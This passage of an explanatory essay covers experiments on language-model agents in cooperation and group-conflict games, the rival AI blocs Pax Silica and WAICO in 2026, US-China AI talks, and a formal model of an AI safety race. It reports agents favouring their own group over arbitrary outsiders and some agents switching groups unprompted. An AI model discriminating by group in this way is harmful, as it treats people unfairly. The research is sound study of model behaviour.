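Researchers have recently repeated some of this work with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing a game in words and asking the model to choose a move. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested three small models, Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b. In each tournament, six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. The researchers labeled the choices "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid hinting at the right answer.

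In one version, all the agents played each other without teams. In another, two teams of three played only against each other. In the combined version, agents faced both teammates and rivals. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Model | Repeated play without teams | Play against rivals only | Play with teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
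| Qwen3 14b | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14b | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined version, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. In the first round of a match in that version, before they knew whom they were facing, Qwen3 cooperated 39 percent of the time and Phi4 43 percent, compared with 26 to 29 percent in the other versions. Cogito cooperated most when it played only against rivals. It also answered more questions about the game incorrectly, so Tonini and Galke suspect it didn't understand the game well.

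The instructions may explain much of the increase. Without teams, each player's goal was the highest personal score, but in the combined version it was the highest group and personal score. Two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. A player who wants a high team score should therefore always cooperate with a teammate, even if no other team exists. No tournament gave players a team goal without a rival team, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rivalry from that of the goal.

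The resemblance to the people in Papua New Guinea is also limited. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of team loyalty and discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so they may reproduce the pattern for different reasons than people do. The models also had no money or children to lose. All six players were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, so their behavior is weak evidence about a state, where officials, companies and voters often want different things.

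Competition doesn't always help language models work together, either. *The Energy Society* (2026) contrasts these tournaments with an experiment in which models had to compete in debates to survive. The models became too competitive and performed worse.

Other simulations examine threats from a rival group. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents in a virtual town into two groups and followed them for three simulated days. They repeatedly told some agents that the other group threatened their safety and resources, and others that it threatened their traditions. Material threats increased hostile acts about twice as strongly as threats to traditions did, on the researchers' statistical scale, and threats to traditions added nothing when a material threat was already present. Peaceful contact between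 the groups reduced later hostility. But in describing the threats, the researchers told the agents that they "strongly feel" threatened, which comes close to telling them how to act. The researchers present such simulations as a complement to research on people, not a replacement.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. Most societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The agents divided points among one another for ten rounds, and then each made further choices between a member of its own group and an outsider.

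When agents had to give away all ten points, the group name alone often produced strong favouritism. Among the 12 models that showed this, the typical gap was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. What agents had seen others do then mattered more. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of experience added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism. When Chen replaced this experience with an invented history in which an agent's own group had favoured the other group, all 15 models favoured outsiders.

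Attacks by a rival group had no consistent effect on favouritism. After five rounds in which the rival group excluded, blamed and robbed an agent's group, favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o agents and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1 agents. In societies with a neutral third group, agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to switch groups. Every GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra agent did so to leave the group under attack, although none had said it would. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group.

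GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 split points evenly in nearly every live game. But when Chen showed them an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members, both gave their own side more than 5 extra points. They had stayed fair in the live games because every copy began with an even split and then saw the others do the same. Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own side less than 1 extra point after seeing the same kind of history, so even among recent models, a group's behaviour doesn't always spread to its members.

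## Cooperation inside the American and Chinese AI blocs

The United States and China each lead an organisation of countries that cooperate on AI. The American one, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and deals mainly with supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 to promote cooperation and common rules. The two organisations are competing for members, so their record gives some idea of whether countries behave like the volunteers in the experiments.

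### What the experiments would predict

| Prediction | Basis in the experiments | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute more as the rivalry sharpens | People often gave more when their group had a rival, especially if the rival also made giving cheaper | Members sign statements but spend and give up no more than before |
| Members punish free-riders or shut them out | In one experiment, people with a rival group spent about twice as much on punishing free-riders | Countries that contribute nothing, or that help the other side, keep all their benefits |
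| Each bloc presses shared members to choose | The team that a shared member chose gave more than teams whose shared member could split her tokens | Countries belong to both blocs at no cost, or only one bloc objects |

None of these predictions follows strictly from the results. Most experiments compared groups that had a rival with groups that had none, but the United States and China were rivals long before either organisation existed. In the experiment with a shared member, the experimenters made her choose, and the teams had no chance to demand that she choose.

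A test also needs a measure of contributions, and signatures on agreements are a poor one. For a country, the equivalent of giving up tokens would be paying for something that mostly benefits its partners, turning down profitable sales to the other side, or accepting a risk on the bloc's behalf.

### What Pax Silica's members have promised

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. Almost all had joined before China launched WAICO, so WAICO can't explain most of the growth, although the wider rivalry might.

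Another 2026 document, the AI Opportunity Statement, commits its 35 signatories to even less. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, reports that they agree symbolically on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

The Pax Silica Declaration is short and non-binding. Japan's foreign ministry published it in full with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories say what they "affirm", "seek" and "intend". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted data networks and cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, a phrase that lets each country keep its own rules. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology.

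The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no sums of money, deadlines or penalties. It does not mention China or stop a signatory from joining another organisation. The copy that the Government of Lithuania posted in September 2026 has the same wording, so the signatories had apparently not required exclusive membership by then.

Some governments have promised money or land. In early 2026 the United States announced plans to put $250 million into a consortium that would invest in energy and critical minerals. The Philippines agreed to host an industrial hub of about 4,000 acres at New Clark City, despite opposition from farmers' organisations. But both governments expect something in return, whether secure supplies or factories and jobs, so neither is clearly making a sacrifice.

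Many countries seem to have joined for their own benefit. Nine new parties signed at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes officials from at least two dozen countries seeking partnerships and investment there.

The United States has also made its AI technology easier for partners to get. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the American government withdrew in May 2025, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts that rule with Pax Silica, which promises partners the full range of American AI technology. As of March 2026, the offer had no licensing requirements.

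The same analysis gives two examples of members who keep their options open. The United Arab Emirates increasingly works with China to develop its AI capacity, and India wants its own AI systems and still depends heavily on Chinese technology. Both joined Pax Silica in early 2026 and have stayed in it. They may not count as free-riders, since the Declaration never said what members have to contribute. That vagueness is a problem for the second prediction, because players in Nottingham could see exactly what each teammate had spent and punished those who spent too little, while Pax Silica's members have no agreed contribution to compare each other against.

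### China's organisation

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its members are supposed to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the principle of "joint contribution and shared benefits". The ministry's account does not specify how much members will contribute. An agreement that creates an organisation can lead to membership fees and voting rules, so WAICO may eventually require more of its members than Pax Silica does.

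Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Seven more signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026). By 19 August, 38 countries had signed (ChinaTechNews, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

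Chinese leaders present WAICO as open to the whole world. President Xi Jinping said it would answer the call of the Global South and unite the international community, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the conference where Xi announced it. In a position paper for the United Nations that July, China wrote that all countries have the right to choose their own path in digital technology.

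This is the language of universal cooperation, and China has an interest in using it because it can more easily attract countries with American ties by telling them they need not give anything up. It is also too early to tell whether WAICO's members will fund it or punish those that don't.

Countries can use some Chinese AI models whether or not they join WAICO. García-Herrero (2026) notes in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that people around the world download and run open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, whose developers have published the trained parameters. Once a company has released the parameters, it can't take them back.

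Open-weight models help users in both blocs, like contributions to a global pool, but they also take customers from American companies that charge for access, so they don't exactly match any one pool in the experiments. Their developers presumably also hope to gain from them, which means that releasing a model isn't necessarily a sacrifice.

### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica documents in Washington (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Three weeks later, in Shanghai, he signed the agreement that founded WAICO. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua.

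Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (14 August 2026) reports that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that it would exclude them from the American-led coalition if they also joined the Chinese one. The draft describes a signature on the Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

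Stanciuc writes that Kazakhstan's second signature caused alarm in Washington. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* dates the draft to June, which would mean officials wrote it before Kazakhstan joined WAICO. Other accounts of the Reuters report describe the draft as undated, so Orda.kz may have confused the draft with the AI Opportunity Statement, which countries signed in June.

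No public report appears to show that Washington sent the letter. In August, Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the State Department refused to discuss the leaked document. A month later, 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Singapore's position, still described the United States as preparing the letter.

The draft is the best, though limited, evidence for the third prediction. It came from the leading state, and there is no sign that other members asked for it. At least ten of the 35 addressees had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so Washington would have been threatening to exclude some countries from a group they had never joined. China says it firmly opposes making countries choose, according to 商傳媒.

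An American official quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, argued that a country can't credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. This worry is reasonable if members share secrets or sensitive equipment. But neither of these texts seems to require much, so it is harder to see what a country could betray by signing both.

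A demand for exclusivity can also backfire. Suppose that membership of Pax Silica is worth 10 to a country and membership of WAICO is worth 4. The country would rather join both, but if it has to choose, it gives up WAICO. If WAICO is worth 12 instead, the same demand makes the country leave Pax Silica. Excluding Kazakhstan would also hurt the American side, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of the minerals that chipmakers need. That makes the threat less believable, and Washington may have had more to gain by leaking or drafting the letter than by acting on it.

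Kazakhstan left neither Pax Silica nor WAICO, and it was still listed among Pax Silica's members in November. RFE/RL (2026) reported in September that Astana was facing demands to choose between them. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) warned that belonging to both could now have consequences. But a later article from the same outlet found that double membership had not stopped Kazakhstan from developing projects with both the United States and China. Chinese companies were already involved in its telecommunications, data centres and robotics, and Kazakhstan was preparing for a technology forum with China on 25 September.

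Singapore was also considering belonging to both groups. It had helped to found Pax Silica, and CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that in September the government told parliament it had an invitation from WAICO and would consider it. Singapore may have joined since. Teo, the minister responsible, said that incompatible AI standards would cause difficulties for Singaporean companies. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by 商傳媒, thought that membership could give Singapore more influence over those standards if WAICO proved effective and independent. Other analysts feared American technology sanctions if Singapore joined.

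ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, has no common position on Pax Silica and WAICO. Singapore and the Philippines were its only members in Pax Silica, while Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were among WAICO's founders. Brunei and Vietnam joined WAICO two weeks later.

The dates don't support reading WAICO's growth to 38 members as defiance of the American letter. WAICO already had 36 signatories by the end of July, two weeks before anyone outside government knew about the draft, and the seven that signed on 31 July did not belong to Pax Silica.

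Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that countries are managing their dependencies rather than choosing sides. A government might want American chips, Chinese telecommunications equipment and investment in its mines from anyone who offers it. How far Washington can prevent this depends on the technology. García-Herrero points out that officials can count chips and stop shipments, but can't do much about models that anyone can download. The threat of exclusion therefore matters most to countries that need advanced hardware.

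### Disputes among America's partners

Controls on chipmaking equipment are the clearest case of a partner giving up sales for the bloc's benefit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stops ASML from selling certain machines to China, every country that worries about Chinese AI may benefit, but ASML loses the sales. The Netherlands and Japan introduced such controls in 2023 under American pressure, more than two years before Pax Silica existed.

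The Netherlands first joined Pax Silica as a partner, without signing the Declaration. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, took part in the first summit but did not sign either. The original signatories therefore did not include two of the most important contributors, and many countries with no comparable industry have signed since.

Dutch officials and companies have argued about how much further to restrict sales to China, and in June 2026 some worried that more restrictions would damage the industry. García-Herrero considers ASML Europe's main source of leverage in AI and thinks Europe is giving it up. A Dutch refusal to add restrictions would look like free-riding to the rest of the bloc, but in the Dutch view the country has already lost more than most, and its partners have not offered to share the loss.

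In 2025 the United States also put tariffs of 15 percent on most goods from two of its partners, Japan and the European Union. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that a common rival brings a group together, although a government may want allies on AI and still want to protect its own manufacturers. That mix is consistent with the experiments, since people in the study by Romano and colleagues trusted their compatriots more than foreigners but also attacked compatriots harder in a contest over money.

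European governments don't want to depend entirely on American technology. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres in Europe for training advanced models. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, despite critics' fears that it would lose control of its export and chip policies. Europe's plans for its own computing capacity are ambiguous evidence about cooperation within the bloc. That capacity could let Europe act independently in a dispute with Washington, but it would also strengthen the bloc if the two stay together, as higher defence spending by one ally strengthens an alliance.

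Commercial rivalry limits cooperation too. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that signatories will get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, while foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that export them. A Japanese or Korean supplier that could have been a partner would then compete with the American consortium. Within the United States and China, AI developers also compete for customers, staff and computing power. This may make each company work harder, as competition between teams often does, but it gives them little reason to share what they learn.

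Partners have also argued about sovereignty. In May 2026 the head of the agency in charge of New Clark City said the United States had asked for the hub to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for its staff, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

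### Members who are paid or pressed

In most of the experiments, group members had the same resources and the same stake in winning. Pax Silica and WAICO each have one member far more powerful than most of the others, which can reward or punish them on its own. Cooperation within either bloc may therefore rise only because the leader is rewarding or threatening the other members more.

The group contest described earlier, in which only the member who values the prize most should spend anything, shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two blocs has a leader that values victory at 1,000 tokens and several partners that each value it at 100. In equilibrium, each leader spends 250 tokens and the partners spend nothing, because spending one more token is then worth 1 to a leader but only 0.1 to a partner. A partner that spends a token therefore loses 0.9. But if the leader pays it slightly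 more than 0.9 to spend the token, the partner gains, and the leader gets a benefit worth 1 for less than the token it would otherwise have to spend itself. The leader could get the same result by threatening to withdraw a benefit worth more than 0.9 to the partner, which would cost the leader nothing if the partner believed the threat and gave in.

If the rivalry intensifies and victory becomes worth more to the leaders, they have reason to offer their partners more in return for help. Partners would then contribute more as the rivalry grew, which would match the first prediction, even if they felt no more loyal to their bloc.

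The main acts of cooperation so far all leave room for this explanation.

| Act | Cost to the country | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the Pax Silica Declaration | little | investment, access to American technology |
| Signing the WAICO agreement | little so far | influence over standards, ties with China |
| Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment | lost sales | security concerns, American pressure |
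| American money for energy and minerals | $250 million, if invested | secure supplies, profit |
| Japanese investment in the United States | up to $550 billion, if Japan carries it out | lower tariffs, profit |

The last of these is by far the largest. Japan promised the investment in 2025 as part of a deal that set the US tariff on Japanese goods at 15 percent, after the United States had threatened 25 percent. Some of the money is meant for chips, minerals and AI, but Japan promised it under tariff pressure and before Pax Silica existed, so it would be misleading to count it as a voluntary gift to the bloc.

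Kazakhstan's behaviour also fits the idea that members join for what they are offered. According to The Times of Central Asia, the country wants foreign capital and technology so that it can process its minerals instead of exporting them raw. Both sides could help with that, and Kazakhstan signed with both. Similarly, Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore quoted by 商傳媒, argued that WAICO could give Singapore AI technology it can't develop alone and make it less dependent on the United States.

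Payment and pressure don't explain everything. Stanciuc notes that China used its control of critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war. That gives countries that buy those minerals their own reason to look for other suppliers. This resembles the lopsided game in Jena, in which members of a group under threat contributed more even though their private incentives had not changed. Japan and South Korea might therefore work with the United States on minerals even if Washington offered them nothing extra. That could also be self-interest, because a second supplier makes a country safer whether or not its partners are safer too.

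Investment and access to technology are probably the better explanation for the countries that joined in the summer of 2026. They signed when the rewards were visible and the obligations were few, and Kazakhstan signed with the other side as soon as it could. The older American allies are harder to judge because shared fears of China, long-standing alliances and American pressure all give them reasons to cooperate. Their behaviour would be more revealing if Washington stopped rewarding cooperation, or if it asked them for a substantial sacrifice and left them free to refuse.

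## Rivalry and restraint between the two blocs

However much partners contribute to each bloc, the United States and China could race harder or agree on limits. In 2026 they continued to race but also agreed on a few limits. How much those limits matter depends on what kind of game they are playing.

### Which game the rivalry resembles

| Game | What would have to be true | Evidence that would support it |
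|---|---|---|
| Wasteful contest | Being ahead is what counts, and the effort produces little else | Each side would gladly spend far less if the other did too |
| Productive competition | The results are useful even to the side that finishes second | People in both countries benefit from each other's models and discoveries |
| Chicken | If neither side slows down, both suffer a disaster worse than losing | One side slows down once it is convinced that the other won't |
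| Attack and defence, with both sides claiming to defend | Each side arms because it expects the other to exploit a lead | Each side eases off when the threat from the other shrinks |

Much civilian AI fits the second row. A model that writes good software is useful whichever country is ahead, and anyone can download the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Chip restrictions, by contrast, hold a rival back at Americans' expense, because when the United States blocks a sale, an American company loses revenue and China loses computing power.

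Official statements can't settle the question, because either side would claim to be defending itself. Each side's behavior when the threat changes would be better evidence. If China fell far behind and the American government still pushed for more speed, fear of China would be a poor explanation. Company spending would be a weaker test, since American developers also compete with one another for customers.

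In one small test so far, access to an American chip has not ended China's pursuit of independence. The United States lets Chinese companies buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, if they have a licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), said the companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. But Washington could withdraw the licences at any time, so even a China that only wanted security would have reason to build its own.

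The rivalry is a game of chicken only if both governments believe that racing could end in disaster for both. Their agreements suggest that they take some shared dangers seriously, but there is no public sign that either has slowed its AI development as a result. The rivalry therefore looks like productive competition in commerce and attack and defence in security, where each side can plausibly claim to be the defender.

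### The September agreement

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. These would be the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After the summit, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, concluded that strategic competition "remains unchanged" and that future meetings would limit risks rather than resolve the main conflicts.

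The United States and China had several disputes over AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes American accusations that China was copying American AI through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China denied it. The two countries also disagreed about chip sales and regulation, and had yet to work out how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

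At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed this, the White House in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and China through Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement still called it artificial intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

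A communication channel could help if fear is driving the rivalry. In the earlier attacker-defender example, a group should pay for defence if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 percent. Suppose one country's AI system accidentally breaks into another country's computers, and the second country now puts the chance of an attack at 40 percent. A prompt and believable explanation might lower that estimate to 20 percent, and the second country would no longer have a reason to arm. The same explanation would not discourage a country that wanted the lead for its own sake.

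The channel also has to work in a crisis. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. Earlier channels between the two countries have a poor record. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow if an AI system is spreading through a network. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Beijing rarely uses such links in crises.

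The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union did better. According to Lawfare, leaders used it to try to calm several crises, including the Six-Day War. But the two countries set it up after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how close they could come to nuclear war, and no AI incident has yet frightened American and Chinese leaders as much.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue on AI risks and incidents if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both see some value in it. A scope of "risks and benefits" is broad. The two governments have also so far planned the talks around the presidents' meetings, so a cancelled summit could easily disrupt the talks.

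Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

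### Chip restrictions and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened its chip restrictions. The United States already banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if their customers include companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or certain other countries.

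The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. It took effect immediately, but companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, so this measure against China also burdens an American partner.

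The immediate cause was probably a scandal rather than a change of strategy. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the wish for good relations only delayed the restrictions.

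Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

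The next day Bessent told an interviewer that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. These details come from the American side. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

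By 5 December the two governments had made no further AI agreement public. The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so they will have less time for AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip restrictions as one possible test of the détente.

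### Why restraint and racing can coexist

The events of 2026 only partly fit a simple reading of the experiments, which predicts that hostility between the groups will last. The two governments talked more and agreed on some limits, and their presidents still met three days after a new round of chip restrictions. But neither government gave up computing power, delayed a model or accepted a limit that the other could check.

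Rivalry and restraint can coexist because they concern different choices. Neither government gains from a war that starts by mistake, so both can keep an incident channel open while giving up almost nothing in the race. Both may also have their own reasons for wanting human officers to approve major attacks, in which case the military agreement commits them to what they would have done anyway. With chips, however, each government thinks that more computing power for one side is a loss for the other.

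The agreements are therefore weak evidence that the race has eased. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment, groups made peace when one group stopped contributing altogether, a move its rivals could see and match. Washington and Beijing have not offered each other anything as visible. Even the offer to talk could be misread. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators took it as a sign that the Trump administration feared China was gaining the upper hand.

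The risk of accidental conflict may have fallen slightly, but only if the channel works. The race for computing power intensified somewhat in November, and the rest of the competition seems to have continued much as before.

### The case for staying ahead

Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says hackers are using in attacks. The argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, because a country with better models can find and repair weaknesses in its own software before others exploit them. A lead might also give that country time to test its models and more influence over any international rules.

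The group contest offers some support for holding a rival back as well. Suppose each bloc acts as a single player in the lottery version, with a prize worth 1,000 tokens to each. On equal terms, each spends 250, as before, and can expect to gain 250. Now suppose that chip restrictions make each unit of effort cost China 2 tokens instead of 1. If *X* is the American effort and *Y* the Chinese effort, the two blocs stop adding effort when

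1,000 × *Y* = (*X* + *Y*)²

1,000 × *X* = 2 × (*X* + *Y*)²

Together these give *X* = 2*Y*, so *Y* is about 111 and *X* about 222. The table shows the result in tokens.

| | Each bloc spends | American chance of winning | American expected gain | Chinese expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 250 | 1/2 | 250 | 250 |
| Restrictions double China's costs | 222 | 2/3 | 444 | 111 |

The restrictions improve America's chances and reduce the waste, since the blocs spend 444 tokens in total instead of 500. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips. If those chips were equally good, China's expected gain would return to 250, so it should be willing to pay up to 139 tokens a round to make them. The commentators cited by Asia Times say that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Whether the restrictions preserve the American lead therefore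 depends on how long China takes to replace the chips it can't buy. The model also leaves out the possibility that the winner's own AI causes a disaster.

### The case against racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models that possibility with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

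A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − *d* to that team, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It prefers to overtake when

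*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e* or 1, whichever is lower, because with any more caution it would lose the race. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster. The numbers depend on the units chosen for capability and are not forecasts.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
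| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When the teams are evenly matched, each keeps cutting its precautions below the other's until neither takes any. This happens even when enmity is 0.25 or 0.5, levels at which both teams would prefer a safe victory by their rival to a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the average gap is one third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because teams that know they are close take more risks. This is a reason for participants in the new dialogue to be careful about what they reveal. Sharing methods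 for testing AI models need not reveal how capable those models are, and it might make safety easier to achieve, which the race model doesn't account for.

The model rests on strong assumptions:

- The first powerful AI decides the race, whereas companies have so far released a series of models and their rivals have kept competing.
- Caution always costs speed, although an unreliable model can also cost its developer time and customers.
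- Only the winner's AI can cause harm, which leaves out the cyberattacks that worry Bessent.
- Each team chooses its safety level once and can't negotiate, inspect its rival or learn from a small accident.
- Each team understands the risk it is taking. If teams underestimate it, they will be less careful than the model predicts.

Supporters of an American lead can also draw on this model, since a larger lead makes the race safer at any level of enmity. But the leader in the model can use its advantage only for safety. A real government can use it to get further ahead, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails was an argument for doing that. A lead therefore protects people from the leader's own mistakes only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety.

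Because safety equals *d*/*e*, an action against the other side makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If chip restrictions raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.7, safety would fall from 0.4 to about 0.36. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the model can't be used to determine whether the November restrictions made the race safer.

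Cooperation inside a bloc could also make the race safer if it helps the leader pull ahead, or more dangerous if it helps the trailing bloc catch up or makes the two more hostile. It can also reduce the number of racers. In the example above, when no team knows its own or any other team's capability, *n* teams each choose a safety level of 1/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Four companies with an enmity of 0.6 would each choose about 0.42. If they merged into two national teams and enmity rose to 1, each team would choose 0.5, so the race would be slightly safer despite the greater hostility. Neither Pax Silica nor its Chinese-led counterpart has yet brought this benefit, because neither has merged competing AI developers.
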